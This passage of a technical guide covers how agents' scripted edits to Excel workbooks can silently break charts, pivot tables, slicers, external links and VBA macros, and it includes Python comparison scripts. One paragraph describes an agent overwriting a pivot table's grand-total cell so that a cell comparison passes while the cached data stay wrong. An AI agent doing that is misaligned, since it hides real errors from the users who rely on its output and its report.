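        book, parts = xml("xl/workbook.xml"), related("xl/workbook.xml")
        names = {n.get("name"): n.text or ""
                 for n in book.iterfind(".//{*}definedName")}
        shared = []
        if "xl/sharedStrings.xml" in z.namelist():
            shared = [text(s) for s in xml("xl/sharedStrings.xml")]
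        for s in book.iterfind("{*}sheets/{*}sheet"):
            sheet, part = s.get("name"), parts[s.get(RID)]
            root = xml(part)
            for c in root.iterfind(".//{*}c"):
                v = c.findtext("{*}v")
                if c.get("t") == "s":
                    v = shared[int(v)]
                elif c.get("t") == "inlineStr":
                    v = text(c)
                if v:
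                    col, row = re.match(r"([A-Z]+)(\d+)", c.get("r")).groups()
                    cells[sheet, int(row), column(col)] = plain(v)
            drawing = root.find("{*}drawing")
            if drawing is None:
                continue
            part = related(part)[drawing.get(RID)]
            links = related(part)
            for anchor in xml(part):
                corner = anchor.find("{*}from")
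                at = None if corner is None else tuple(
                    int(corner.findtext("{*}" + t)) + 1 for t in ("row", "col"))
                for chart in anchor.iterfind(".//{*}chart"):
                    found.append((sheet, at, xml(links[chart.get(RID)])))
    for sheet, at, root in found:
        for kind, name, field, part in fields(root):
            ref = part.findtext(".//{*}f") or ""
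            target = names.get(ref.split("!")[-1], ref).replace("'", "")
            resolved = ()
            if m := AREA.fullmatch(target):
                source, c1, r1, c2, r2 = m.groups()
                area = [(source, r, c)
                        for r in range(int(r1), int(r2 or r1) + 1)
                        for c in range(column(c1), column(c2 or c1) + 1)]
                resolved = tuple((i, cells[a]) for i, a in enumerate(area)
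                                 if a in cells)
            cached = tuple((int(p.get("idx")),
                            plain(p.findtext("{*}v") or p.text or ""))
                           for p in part.iterfind(".//{*}pt"))
            out.add((sheet, at, kind, name, field, target, resolved, cached))
    return out

before, after = charts("before.xlsm"), charts("after.xlsm")
for label, lines in (("original", before - after), ("edited", after - before)):
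    for line in sorted(lines, key=str):
        print(label, line)
```

The script identifies a chart by its sheet and position because openpyxl renumbers chart parts. An open LibreOffice bug report also describes a chart file without a stable name. A reference to a whole column or to several ranges needs separate handling. If the plotted cells contain formulas, the script needs a recalculated copy of the edited file, because openpyxl saves formulas without their results.

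For the blank row on Orders, the comparison looks like this:

| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts on Orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Type | column | column | column | none |
| Top-left corner | E4 | E5 | E4 | expected change missing |
| Category reference | A2:A13 | A3:A14 | A2:A13 | expected change missing |
| Value reference | C2:C13 | C3:C14 | C2:C13 | expected change missing |
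| Resolved values | twelve of 100 | twelve of 100 | blank, eleven of 100 | wrong cells |
| Cached values | twelve of 100 | twelve of 100 | twelve of 100 | none |

Cached and resolved values can differ without any damage. If the user asks for a new March amount and the script writes it with openpyxl, the cache keeps the old amount until Excel updates it. A missing cache can also be normal, because charts that openpyxl creates don't have one. But if a chart had a cache and lost it, the agent may have deleted and rebuilt the chart, so its formatting is worth checking.

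For formatting, a picture is more practical than a list of every font and colour. *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* also grades charts from rendered images. The original and edited files should be rendered in the same program, preferably Excel, because another program may draw even an undamaged chart differently. One way to test whether a renderer relies on the cache is to change one cached value to 999 in a copy of the workbook and render it. If a column becomes much taller, the renderer is using the cache, and a stale reference won't show in its images.

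## Pivot tables and external links: stored data cut off from its source

Excel redraws a chart from its cells, but it fills a pivot table from stored data and doesn't reread the source until a refresh. Links to other workbooks also rely on stored values, because the other workbook may be closed or unavailable. An edit can leave these values out of date, which is normal, or cut them off from their source, which is damage, and the sheet can look the same in both cases.

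### How the file stores a pivot table

Suppose the pivot table in the example workbook occupies N3:O9 on the Orders sheet, with a heading, one row for each of the five regions and a grand total of 1,200. Microsoft's *Working with PivotTables* describes three pieces of a pivot table, each stored in its own part of the file. The layout part records where the table sits and which fields supply its rows, columns, filters and values. The cache definition names the source and lists its fields. The cached records hold a copy of the source data, one record per row.

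Shortened, the cache definition looks like this:

```xml
<pivotCacheDefinition r:id="rId1" recordCount="12">
  <cacheSource type="worksheet">
    <worksheetSource ref="A1:C13" sheet="Orders"/>
  </cacheSource>
  <cacheFields count="3">
    <cacheField name="Month"> ... </cacheField>
    <cacheField name="Region">
      <sharedItems count="5"><s v="North"/><s v="South"/> ... </sharedItems>
    </cacheField>
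    <cacheField name="Amount"> ... </cacheField>
  </cacheFields>
</pivotCacheDefinition>
```

The record for March could be `<r><x v="2"/><x v="0"/><n v="100"/></r>`. Each `x` entry gives a position, counted from 0, in its field's list of shared items, so these two stand for March and North. The `n` entry stores the amount directly in the record.

The worksheet part has another copy of the results in cells N3:O9. Microsoft describes this copy as "only for display purposes", but a cell comparison reads only this copy. This copy also remains if a program discards the other parts.

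Several pivot tables can share one cache, so a change to a cache definition may affect tables on other sheets.

### How slicers and timelines attach

A slicer is a panel of buttons that filters a pivot table, for example by region. A timeline filters it by date. The slicer panel on the sheet is a drawing, and its settings refer to a slicer cache stored in a separate part of the workbook file. According to Microsoft's *2.6.70 CT_SlicerCacheDefinition*, the slicer cache lists the pivot tables it filters and the field it uses. Microsoft's *2.6.112 CT_TimelineCacheDefinition* describes a similar part for timelines that includes a date filter.

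Microsoft's *2.3.2.1.4 Slicer Cache Relationship to PivotTable View* specifies that, for ordinary worksheet data, a slicer and all the pivot tables it controls must use the same pivot cache. If an agent rebuilds one of two connected pivot tables with a separate cache, the slicer can no longer control both.

openpyxl drops slicers and timelines on saving, but it keeps the layout part, which records the items that a filter hides. Suppose the owner had used a slicer to select only North. After a re-save, the pivot table can still show only North, with no panel beside it to explain why the total is low.

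A Go library documented on pkg.go.dev avoids this loss by copying slicers and timelines byte for byte when it saves a workbook. It can't create new ones, because they need linked entries in the extension lists of both the workbook and the worksheet. An agent that has lost a slicer will find it easier to start again from the original file than to rebuild the slicer.

### One month changes from 100 to 1,000

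A user asks an agent to correct the March order from 100 to 1,000. The agent's script writes the new amount into C4 and saves the file. The source now totals 2,100, but the pivot table still shows 1,200:

| Where the total comes from | Before | After the edit | After a refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source cells C2:C13 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Cached records | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Cells of the pivot table | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,100 |

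Recalculating the workbook doesn't update the pivot table, because its cells contain values, not formulas. A formula elsewhere that reads the grand total also keeps using 1,200.

The agent hasn't damaged anything here. In most versions of Excel, if a person types 1,000 into C4, the pivot table is just as out of date until they click Refresh. But the agent should either refresh the table or say in its reply that the table needs refreshing.

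An agent that notices the mismatch may write 2,100 into the grand total's cell. Excel blocks people from typing there, but it can't block a script that edits the file. The cell comparison then passes, although the cached records still add up to 1,200. If a colleague later rearranges or filters the table without refreshing it, Excel redraws it from those records and the old numbers come back.

Stale records can also reveal data the user thought was deleted. If an agent removes a customer's rows from the source before the workbook goes to a client, the cached records may still contain them.

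### How current Excel refreshes

By default, most users still have to refresh a pivot table by hand. They can set it to refresh whenever the workbook opens, and the file stores this setting as `refreshOnLoad` in the cache definition.

Microsoft has been testing a third option, Auto Refresh, since 2025. Kistrina (2025) explains in *Keep data updated with PivotTable Auto Refresh in Excel* that it updates pivot tables as soon as their source changes. Auto Refresh is on by default for new pivot tables and applies to every pivot table with the same source, but it works only with data in the same workbook. If it is off or can't run, Excel shows an indicator that some pivot tables are out of date.

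Auto Refresh does not seem to have reached ordinary users yet. Microsoft's *Refresh PivotTable data* still limits it to members of the Microsoft 365 Insider program. danielc202 (2026) reported in *Missing Auto Refresh In Pivot Table* that some of them lost it after an update to version 2604. Releasebot's *Excel Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's monthly announcements up to November 2026, except June's, and none mentions a general release.

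Even with Auto Refresh on, a pivot table may not reflect an agent's edit. Excel Campus' *Excel PivotTable Auto Refresh Guide* (2025) warns that turning the feature on doesn't pick up earlier changes, and that the user has to make a new change or refresh manually. A script's edit to a closed file is similar, because it was made before Excel opened the file. Neither Kistrina nor Microsoft's support page explains what happens in that case, so an agent shouldn't rely on Auto Refresh there.

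With openpyxl, a script can request a refresh on opening. The library has no official commands for managing pivot tables, but openpyxl's *Pivot Tables* shows how to reach them through an internal list:

```python
pivot = wb["Orders"]._pivots[0]
pivot.cache.refreshOnLoad = True
```

The cells still contain 1,200 until Excel opens the file for editing, so a previewer or another script will read that number. Excel also can't refresh a pivot table on a protected sheet.

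Setting pivot tables to refresh on opening has also caused trouble. In *File with multiple pivots in a sheet needs recovery*, Oakden used openpyxl 3.0.2 to add data to a workbook with two pivot tables on one sheet and set both to refresh on opening. Excel then reported a problem with the file's content and offered to repair it. In openpyxl's *update simply xls table destroy pivot on three sheets*, a user followed a similar procedure for a sales report, and Excel removed the pivot tables as faulty. Neither report establishes that the setting was the cause in every such file, but it is worth opening the result in Excel before sending it to anyone.

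### Damage that looks like staleness

Suppose the agent has changed March to 1,000, so the correct total is 2,100. The table compares a merely stale pivot table with three kinds of damage:

| State of the file | Total before a refresh | Total after a refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Stale, otherwise intact | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Cached records missing, source intact | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| December outside the source range | 1,200 | 2,000 |
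| Pivot table turned into plain cells | 1,200 | 1,200, as there is nothing to refresh |

If the agent's script also inserts a blank row above January with openpyxl, as in the chart example, December can drop out of the pivot table's source range. The range stays at A1:C13, but the data now end in row 14. Refreshing the pivot table is normally the right thing to do, but here it replaces one wrong total with another and adds a row for a blank region.

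If the script inserts a title above the headings instead, the first row of the source no longer has a heading for every column. Excel then cannot refresh the pivot table, because each field needs a name.

The pivot table's recorded position can also become outdated. `insert_rows` moves the table's displayed cells down with the rest of the sheet, but the layout part still lists the table at N3:O9. A refresh then redraws the table in its old position and may leave a stray grand total below it.

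A source range can also be too short even when the software works correctly. If a user adds an order in row 14, just below the source, Excel doesn't extend a fixed range to include it. A source that is an Excel table grows with the table, and one that is a defined name is correct only if the name refers to the right cells.

Missing pivot cache records aren't always a sign of damage. A workbook's owner can leave them out of the file with the `saveData` setting, listed in Microsoft's *PivotCacheDefinition Class*, and Excel can rebuild them while the source is available. But if the source is a database the recipient can't reach, the cached records may be the only copy of the detailed data in the workbook.

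### Pivot tables that turned into text

Early versions of openpyxl could not preserve pivot tables. In *Pivot table changed to plain text after saving file*, Vartanian wanted to use a script to update data that fed a pivot table on another sheet. Loading and saving the workbook destroyed the pivot table, even without any edits. A comparison of cell values would have missed the loss because the numbers stayed the same.

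According to its change log, openpyxl added support for reading and writing pivot tables in version 2.5.0-a1, from May 2017. An August 2017 change fixed an error with pivot tables whose source wasn't a worksheet. Current versions are meant to preserve existing pivot tables, but not to create them. As with charts, the warning that openpyxl destroys every pivot table is years out of date.

A pivot chart can break even if its pivot table is preserved. openpyxl's *Pivot Chart from xlsx file is being modified to Normal Chart* describes a dashboard template that a script filled with new data. The pivot tables refreshed correctly when Excel opened the file, but the charts were no longer connected to them and plotted only part of the results. A chart like this can look fine with the old data, since it may not leave anything out until the pivot table grows.

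Paul Thompson reported a more drastic fault in Calc, LibreOffice's spreadsheet program. When Calc 24.2.1 opened a file containing a pivot table and a bar chart based on it, both made in Excel 2021, the two were missing. Saving the file from Calc made the loss permanent. Thompson found the fault while preparing a test file for another bug, in which Excel had to repair the drawings in workbooks saved by Calc. As of May 2024, the report listed no fix, and another participant was asking whether Calc supported this combination of pivot table and chart.

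LibreOffice keeps a list of bugs that make it save .xlsx files Excel can't open. In November 2025, the list included ten fixed bugs with pivot tables and two open ones. One open bug crashes Excel when a filter on years is changed, and the other produces a corrupt file when a pivot table has a custom field name. The list doesn't include Thompson's report, so it isn't a complete guide to what can go wrong.

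None of these reports is about an AI agent's output, but even an agent that only recalculates a workbook in LibreOffice runs the same risk.

### How the file stores an external link

An external link has a similar split between a source and a stored copy. Suppose column D of Orders compares each amount with a monthly budget from another workbook. There are two links, to budget-2025.xlsx and budget-2026.xlsx. Both workbooks have a sheet called Budget, with 90 a month in the older one and 110 in the newer one. Excel displays the full path of the newer file in D2, but the formula in the file is shorter:

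```
C2-[2]Budget!$C$2
```

The number in brackets is an index. It refers to the second entry in the workbook part's list of external references, which leads to a numbered part, `xl/externalLinks/externalLink2.xml`:

```xml
<externalLink>
  <externalBook r:id="rId1">
    <sheetNames><sheetName val="Budget"/></sheetNames>
    <sheetDataSet>
      <sheetData sheetId="0">
        <row r="2"><cell r="C2"><v>110</v></cell></row>
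      </sheetData>
    </sheetDataSet>
  </externalBook>
</externalLink>
```

This part stores the last values that Excel read from the budget workbook, so Excel can calculate D2 as −10 without opening that workbook, as long as the formula, the list and the link part still match. The part's relationship file contains the path to the budget workbook.

If a program wrote the two links in the opposite order, the formula would look the same but use the 2025 budget, and D2 would become 10. If an agent deleted the apparently unused 2025 link, the list would have only one entry and `[2]` would refer to nothing.

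### What `keep_links` does

openpyxl's `load_workbook` has an option called `keep_links`, which determines whether links to other workbooks are preserved. The openpyxl documentation gives its default as True, so an ordinary re-save keeps them. The change log entry for the option, which PyUp reproduces, mentions that external links contain cached copies. These can be large, which is a reason to skip them when a script only reads a workbook.

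With `keep_links=False`, openpyxl leaves out the link parts when it saves a workbook, but the formulas still contain indexes such as `[2]`. Excel may report a problem with the file and remove those formulas. The last known values are also lost, because openpyxl saves formulas without their results and the other copy was in the link part. An agent can cause this loss by copying the option from a script written for fast reading.

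The default setting isn't completely safe either. According to the openpyxl user report *external links corruption by new Excel*, newer versions of Excel add an `alternateUrls` element to a link part when somebody enters or edits a linked formula, and saving the workbook with openpyxl then corrupts the link. You can check whether your installed version of openpyxl has this problem by using it to re-save a copy of a workbook with such a link, then opening the copy in Excel.

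### The LibreOffice bug that changes link paths

A business received order forms from a supplier, and Excel reported them as corrupt after LibreOffice had saved them. The user who reported the problem to LibreOffice traced it to the path in the link's relationship file. On Linux, LibreOffice had added `../` steps before the Windows path, changing `C:/path/to/file.xls` to `../../../../C:/path/to/file.xls`. On Windows, an older version seemed to remove the part of the file name before the first space. When the user restored the original path by hand, Excel opened the file without reporting corruption.

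The user saw the altered path in versions 7.3.2 to 7.4.2. A tester traced the extra steps to a change in the 7.2 series, but noted that LibreOffice was already rewriting the path in another way before then. Another tester couldn't reproduce the error in Excel, so the altered path may not trigger it in every file. The bug was still open in November 2025.

This fault is easy to trigger by accident. The business only filled in a form and sent it back. It had no access to the linked files and no reason to touch the links.

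Two other bugs involve the connection between an external link and the formula or name that uses it. In LibreOffice's *FILESAVE XLSX Updating external link used in formula does not save*, a tester using a 7.2 test version pointed a formula at a different workbook and saved the file. When the tester reopened it, the formula was `=[2]sheet1!b3`, and the list of links had an extra entry called "[2]", as if the index were a file name. The other bug affects the broken name mentioned in the section on defined names, which, according to the LibreOffice report, lost its link when a tester saved an unchanged file with a 7.1 test version.

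### Comparing pivot tables and links

The script below lists each pivot table's settings, the slicers and timelines, the external links, and every cell formula or defined name that uses a link. It replaces the link's index in those formulas and names with the path it refers to.

```python
import posixpath, re, zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET

RID = ("{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/"
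       "2006/relationships}id")
INDEX = re.compile(r"(?<!\w)\[(\d+)\](?![\],:])")
REFRESH = {"refreshOnLoad": "0", "enableRefresh": "1",
           "saveData": "1", "invalid": "0"}

def pivot(table, cache, records):
    columns = cache.findall("{*}cacheFields/{*}cacheField")
    fields = [c.get("name") for c in columns]
    plain = {"true": "1", "false": "0"}

    def used(path, key):
        numbers = [int(f.get(key)) for f in table.iterfind(path)]
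        return [fields[n] if n >= 0 else "(values)" for n in numbers]

    hidden = []
    for c, f in zip(columns, table.iterfind("{*}pivotFields/{*}pivotField")):
        labels = (c.findall("{*}fieldGroup/{*}groupItems/*")
                  or c.findall("{*}sharedItems/*"))
        hidden += [(c.get("name"), labels[int(i.get("x"))].get("v"))
                   for i in f.iterfind("{*}items/{*}item")
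                   if i.get("h") in ("1", "true") and i.get("x")]
    return {
        "position": table.find("{*}location").get("ref"),
        "source": [dict(e.items()) for e in cache.find("{*}cacheSource").iter()],
        "fields": fields,
        "rows": used("{*}rowFields/{*}field", "x"),
        "columns": used("{*}colFields/{*}field", "x"),
        "values": used("{*}dataFields/{*}dataField", "fld"),
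        "functions": [f.get("subtotal", "sum")
                      for f in table.iterfind("{*}dataFields/{*}dataField")],
        "filters": [[f.get(k) for k in ("fld", "item", "type", "stringValue1")]
                    for path in ("{*}pageFields/{*}pageField",
                                 "{*}filters/{*}filter")
                    for f in table.iterfind(path)],
        "hidden items": hidden,
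        "calculated": [e.get("formula") for e in cache.iter()
                       if e.get("formula")],
        "refresh": {k: plain.get(v, v)
                    for k, v in (REFRESH | dict(cache.items())).items()
                    if k in REFRESH},
        "records": None if records is None else len(records.findall("{*}r")),
    }

def listing(path):
    out, links = {}, {}
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
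        def xml(part):
            return ET.fromstring(z.read(part))

        def related(part):
            folder, file = posixpath.split(part)
            rels = f"{folder}/_rels/{file}.rels"
            found = {}
            for r in xml(rels) if rels in z.namelist() else ():
                target = r.get("Target")
                if r.get("TargetMode") != "External":
                    target = posixpath.normpath(
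                        posixpath.join("/" + folder, target)).lstrip("/")
                found[r.get("Id")] = (r.get("Type").split("/")[-1], target)
            return found

        def resolve(m):
            return f"[{links.get(m[1], 'no link ' + m[1])}]"

        book, parts = xml("xl/workbook.xml"), related("xl/workbook.xml")
        for i, ref in enumerate(book.iterfind(".//{*}externalReference"), 1):
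            part = parts[ref.get(RID)][1]
            source = xml(part)[0]
            links[str(i)] = related(part).get(source.get(RID), (None, None))[1]
            out["link", str(i)] = (links[str(i)], [
                c.findtext("{*}v") for c in source.iterfind(".//{*}cell")])
        for n in book.iterfind(".//{*}definedName"):
            if INDEX.search(n.text or ""):
                key = "name", n.get("name"), n.get("localSheetId", "")
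                out[key] = INDEX.sub(resolve, n.text)
        for kind, part in parts.values():
            if kind in ("slicerCache", "timelineCache"):
                root = xml(part)
                out[kind, root.get("name")] = (root.get("sourceName"), sorted(
                    p.get("name")
                    for p in root.iterfind("{*}pivotTables/{*}pivotTable")))
        for s in book.iterfind("{*}sheets/{*}sheet"):
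            sheet, part = s.get("name"), parts[s.get(RID)][1]
            for c in xml(part).iterfind(".//{*}c"):
                f = c.findtext("{*}f") or ""
                if INDEX.search(f):
                    out["formula", sheet, c.get("r")] = INDEX.sub(resolve, f)
            for kind, target in related(part).values():
                if kind == "pivotTable":
                    table = xml(target)
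                    cache = dict(related(target).values())["pivotCacheDefinition"]
                    rec = dict(related(cache).values()).get("pivotCacheRecords")
                    found = pivot(table, xml(cache), rec and xml(rec))
                    for key, value in found.items():
                        out["pivot", sheet, table.get("name"), key] = value
    return out

before, after = listing("before.xlsm"), listing("after.xlsm")
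for key in sorted(before.keys() | after.keys()):
    if before.get(key) != after.get(key):
        print(key, before.get(key), "->", after.get(key))
```

If a pivot table has lost its cache definition, the script stops with an error, which itself counts as a finding. The script doesn't detect a stale cache, because the cache is the same in both files. Detecting one requires comparing the source rows in the edited file with that file's cached records. The listing omits the last refresh date because any legitimate refresh changes it.

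Excel may store one formula for a whole group of cells, while openpyxl writes it out for each cell. After a re-save, the script can therefore report existing linked formulas as new.

In this invented output, the agent changed March to 1,000 and inserted the blank row above January. The original workbook also had a slicer for regions.

| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
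| Position | N3:O9 | N4:O10 | N3:O9 | expected change missing |
| Source | Orders A1:C13 | Orders A1:C14 | Orders A1:C13 | expected change missing |
| Fields | Month, Region, Amount | Month, Region, Amount | Month, Region, Amount | none |
| Hidden items | none | none | none | none |
| Calculated items | none | none | none | none |
| Refresh on opening | off | off | off | none |
| Records | 12 | 12 | 12 | none |
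| Region slicer | present | present | missing | collateral change |

If the agent had set the pivot table to refresh when the file opens, the comparison would show that too. The change would be reasonable here if the agent mentioned it, but the pivot table would then refresh from the stale source range as soon as someone opened the file for editing.

For links, the order alone doesn't matter as long as every formula still leads to the right workbook. Here a program has swapped the two budget links without updating the formula:

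| Line | Original | Expected | Edited file | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 1 | budget-2025.xlsx | budget-2025.xlsx | budget-2026.xlsx | order changed |
| Link 2 | budget-2026.xlsx | budget-2026.xlsx | budget-2025.xlsx | order changed |
| Formula text in D2 | `C2-[2]Budget!$C$2` | `C2-[2]Budget!$C$2` | `C2-[2]Budget!$C$2` | none |
| Workbook that D2 uses | budget-2026.xlsx | budget-2026.xlsx | budget-2025.xlsx | wrong workbook |
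| Result in D2 | −10 | −10 | 10 | wrong number |

A link can break even when the comparison finds no change in its path. Excel often stores the path to a nearby workbook relative to the folder of the file that links to it. If the agent saves its output in another folder, the path may no longer lead to budget-2026.xlsx, and the next attempt to update the link will then fail.

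## VBA macros: code that is lost, or kept but no longer fits the sheet

The addresses in a pivot table or an external link are in XML, so a script can read and correct them. Macro code is in a binary part, which openpyxl either drops or copies unchanged. Dropping it removes every macro in the workbook, while copying it may leave addresses in the code that the edit has made wrong.

### How the file stores macros

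Microsoft's *2.1.7.56 VBA Project* allows only one VBA project part (`xl/vbaProject.bin`) per package and requires a relationship to it from the workbook part. The part contains smaller files called streams. *VBA Project References* (Stevens, 2023) explains that a compressed stream named `dir` lists the modules and the outside libraries that the code uses. Excel also compresses the source code, so searching the part for `B5` may find nothing even if a macro reads that cell.

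Suppose the macro in the example workbook is called ShowTax and a button on Orders runs it:

```vba
Sub ShowTax()
    Dim rate As Double
    rate = Worksheets("Inputs").Range("B5").Value
    MsgBox rate * Application.Sum(Worksheets("Orders").Range("C2:C13"))
End Sub
```

It displays 240, which is 20% of the year's orders. A button is only one of several connections between code and sheets:

| Connection | Example | What it depends on |
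|---|---|---|
| Form control | a button that runs ShowTax | the macro name stored with the control |
| ActiveX control | a button that runs `CommandButton1_Click` | the control's name and the sheet's code name |
| Event procedure, which Excel runs when something happens | `Workbook_Open` | the code name of the workbook or sheet |
| Function used in a cell | `=MyMortgageCalc(200000, 25)` | the function's name |

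A *code name* is an internal label that stays the same when a user renames a sheet's tab. In a thread about the JavaScript library SheetJS, *Persisting macros to new xlsm results in Workbook_Open method not working*, a developer confirms that macros work in a re-saved file only if code names are set. openpyxl writes the workbook's code name back. But if an agent deletes a sheet and creates another with the same tab name, the new sheet lacks the old code name, and the old event procedures don't run for it.

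Event procedures also don't run while a script edits the file. For example, a procedure might enter the current date beside a rate whenever somebody changes the rate. If an agent changes the rate with openpyxl, the old date stays. The user tommyguy warns about this in *Using Claude Cowork with Excel*, notes on an Anthropic agent that edits a saved copy of the workbook with openpyxl.

### Saving under the wrong file type

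The package states a content type for the workbook part, and macro workbooks have their own. If this type doesn't match the file's extension, Excel won't open the file. In openpyxl, the `keep_vba` option decides both whether the code is kept and which content type the library writes. Most of the results below come from the openpyxl tutorial:

| Original | `keep_vba` | Saved as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
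| .xlsm | off | .xlsm | Excel won't open it |
| .xlsm | off | .xlsx | opens, but without macros |
| .xlsm | on | .xlsm | opens with its macros |
| .xlsx | off | .xlsm | Excel won't open it |
| .xlsx | on | .xlsx | Excel won't open it |
| .xltm (macro template) | on | .xlsm | Excel won't open it |

An agent that forgets the option therefore either delivers a file that doesn't open or loses the code. The loss is harder to notice because the resulting .xlsx file looks normal until someone notices a missing button or Excel recalculates a cell that uses a lost function and shows `#NAME?`. Renaming an unopenable .xlsm file to .xlsx may let Excel open it, but the macros are still missing.

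This can also happen through pandas, a Python library for data analysis that uses openpyxl to append to workbooks. The user maximrobi ran code that should have changed nothing and got an .xlsm file that looked intact but wouldn't open.

Always turning the option on doesn't work either. Kmhor (2022) had done so for workbooks without macros, and Excel could no longer open the saved .xlsx files. Clark replied that version 3.2 would go by the file extension instead, but openpyxl has withdrawn a beta of that version as "Not ready". Until then, a script can set the option from the original's extension and save under the same one:

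```python
wb = load_workbook(path, keep_vba=path.lower().endswith((".xlsm", ".xltm")))
```

Anthropic's *XLSX*, a set of spreadsheet instructions for Claude, warns that an .xlsm file loses its macros without openpyxl's `keep_vba=True` option. It also requires the agent to use LibreOffice to recalculate any workbook that has formulas. This saves the file a second time, and the openpyxl option has no effect on that save. Harvey, a legal AI company, tells its agent that VBA macros are out of scope. That is safe if the agent leaves macro workbooks alone, but an agent that thinks the rule covers only writing macros may re-save an .xlsm file to change a cell and lose the macros.

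### What `keep_vba` preserves

The list of paths to copy in the openpyxl source code has these consequences:

| Item | After a re-save with `keep_vba` |
|---|---|
| Macro code | copied byte for byte |
| VML drawings (an older format that holds form controls) | copied if the file number has one digit |
| Settings of form controls and ActiveX controls | copied, but the sheet's new relationship file doesn't link to them |
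| Pictures in EMF format | copied |
| Custom ribbon buttons | copied |
| Signature of the macro code | copied, but without its link |
| Drawn shapes that run a macro when clicked | lost |

Form controls can survive the missing link because the file describes them more than once. In the thread *Scripting button using openpyxl*, Marathe (2015) reported a missing button whose macro still ran by hand. John Bovey, who wrote openpyxl's macro support, found that the information for drawing a control seemed to be in the file three times: in the VML drawing, in a newer drawing part and in the worksheet part. His fix used the VML copy, and Marathe confirmed that it brought the button back.

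ActiveX controls have fared worse. In *activex control changing to picture*, Dewalque (2017) loaded and saved a workbook with openpyxl's `keep_vba` option on, and its ActiveX controls turned into pictures. An option button made as a form control survived. In 2024, Markus Schmid reported that openpyxl had deleted an ActiveX button and a dropdown from a template, although the code was still in Excel's editor.

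Sometimes only part of a workbook is affected. In *Saved .xslm file must be repaired to open; file loaded with keep_vba=true*, Yee (2018) describes writing data to a protected workbook from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Excel then had to repair the file, and radio buttons disappeared from half of the sheets that had them. Clark suspected control properties that openpyxl doesn't support, and said it handles VBA on a "best try" basis with no guarantee.

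The one-digit limit on file numbers could also explain Yee's result, though nobody in the thread tested this. The pattern in the source code matches `vmlDrawing9.vml` but not `vmlDrawing10.vml`. Unless the sheet also has comments, openpyxl leaves out the tenth drawing but still writes a link to it. That broken link is a plausible reason for Excel to repair the file.

Excel can need to repair a workbook even when a script has changed no cells. The script in skmor's *saving xlsm file results in error & non-working Macros* only selected a sheet and saved the file, but Excel then reported an error and the macros could no longer be clicked.

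Ordinary .xlsx files can also contain form controls, such as check boxes that write TRUE or FALSE to a cell. openpyxl drops these controls because it keeps the link to their drawing only when `keep_vba` is on. But turning that option on gives an .xlsx file the wrong content type.

Other software has similar faults. In *VS Code Extension Corrupts ActiveX buttons* (2026), a user viewed an .xlsm file in a VS Code extension without changing anything, and its ActiveX buttons became invisible shapes. The company's support staff could not reproduce it. None of these reports involves an AI agent.

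### Unchanged code that reads the wrong cell

Even a perfect copy of the code can give a wrong result. The new row for the inflation rate moves the tax rate to B6, but ShowTax still reads B5, so it displays 60 instead of 240.

Doing the insertion in Excel doesn't help. Excel updates formulas and defined names, but to Excel the `"B5"` in the macro is ordinary text.

| Edit | Formula `=1000*TaxRate` | ShowTax |
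|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 240 |
| Row inserted with openpyxl | 50 | 60 |
| Row inserted in Excel | 200 | 60 |
| Inputs renamed to Assumptions in Excel | 200 | stops with an error |

If the macro used `Range("TaxRate")` instead, it would still display 240 after an insertion in Excel. After an insertion with openpyxl, it would display 240 only if the script also updated the name. Deleting the name would stop the macro with an error, as renaming the sheet does.

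Many macros contain the line `On Error Resume Next`, which makes VBA skip failing statements without showing an error. If ShowTax contained that line, renaming Inputs would leave `rate` at its initial value of zero, and the macro would report a tax of 0.

Controls also store addresses, such as a check box's linked cell or a list box's source range. Excel updates these addresses when it inserts a row, but openpyxl copies the old ones.

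An agent that has only openpyxl can't correct the macro, because the library preserves VBA code but can't edit it. The agent can avoid inserting the row, or tell the user which line of the macro needs changing.

### Signed macros

An owner can sign a VBA project with a digital certificate so that Office can check who signed it and whether the code has changed since. According to Microsoft's *4.3 Visual Basic for Applications Digital Signature*, the signature covers a hash of the project, not the cells. It therefore stays valid when an edit to the sheet changes a tax rate or leaves a macro reading the wrong cell.

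Re-saving a workbook with openpyxl makes Excel treat its signed macros as unsigned, even though the code is unchanged. The macros then won't run on computers that allow only signed ones. Kolb, in *losing a digital signature during saving*, traced this to `xl/_rels/vbaProject.bin.rels`, a file that links the code to its signature and that openpyxl doesn't copy. Openpyxl does copy the signature files, because their paths begin with `xl/vba`, so a check that only looks for those files would miss the problem.

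If an agent edits the code in Excel, Excel removes the signature too. Microsoft's *Digitally sign your VBA macro project* notes that Excel signs the project again on saving if the original certificate is on the same computer, but an agent's environment is unlikely to have that certificate. The owner should therefore be the one to correct B5 to B6 in a signed macro, which is another reason to leave the tax rate where it is.

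A signature on the whole workbook, by contrast, covers the workbook's contents. Microsoft's *Description of digital signatures and code signing in workbooks in Excel* states that saving the workbook after signing removes this signature, so an agent that makes any edit should mention the removal.

### Comparing macro projects

The hash of `vbaProject.bin` is the quickest comparison. After an openpyxl re-save with `keep_vba`, it should be the same. Excel may change the hash without any change to the source, because the part can also hold a compiled version of the code. In that case, the comparison has to use the source of each module. ovba, a library for the Rust language, can extract it, and so can oletools, a Python package that the script below uses. (Microsoft's own comparison tool can show changed macro code as well.)

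```python
import hashlib, posixpath, re, zipfile
from xml.etree import ElementTree as ET
from oletools.olevba import VBA_Parser

RID = ("{http://schemas.openxmlformats.org/officeDocument/"
       "2006/relationships}id")
CALL = re.compile(r'sheets\("([^"]+)"\)\.Range\("([^"]+)"\)', re.I)
CELL = re.compile(r"'?(.+?)'?!\$?[A-Z]+\$?(\d+).*", re.I)

def text(node):
    return "".join(t.text or "" for t in node.iterfind(".//{*}t"))

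def plain(value):
    try:
        return f"{float(value):.15g}"
    except (TypeError, ValueError):
        return value

def code_name(root, tag):
    element = root.find("{*}" + tag)
    return None if element is None else element.get("codeName")

def macros(path):
    out, rows, parts, shared = {}, {}, {}, []
    with zipfile.ZipFile(path) as z:
        files = z.namelist()

        def xml(part):
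            return ET.fromstring(z.read(part).replace(b"<br>", b"<br/>"))

        def related(part):
            folder, file = posixpath.split(part)
            rels = f"{folder}/_rels/{file}.rels"
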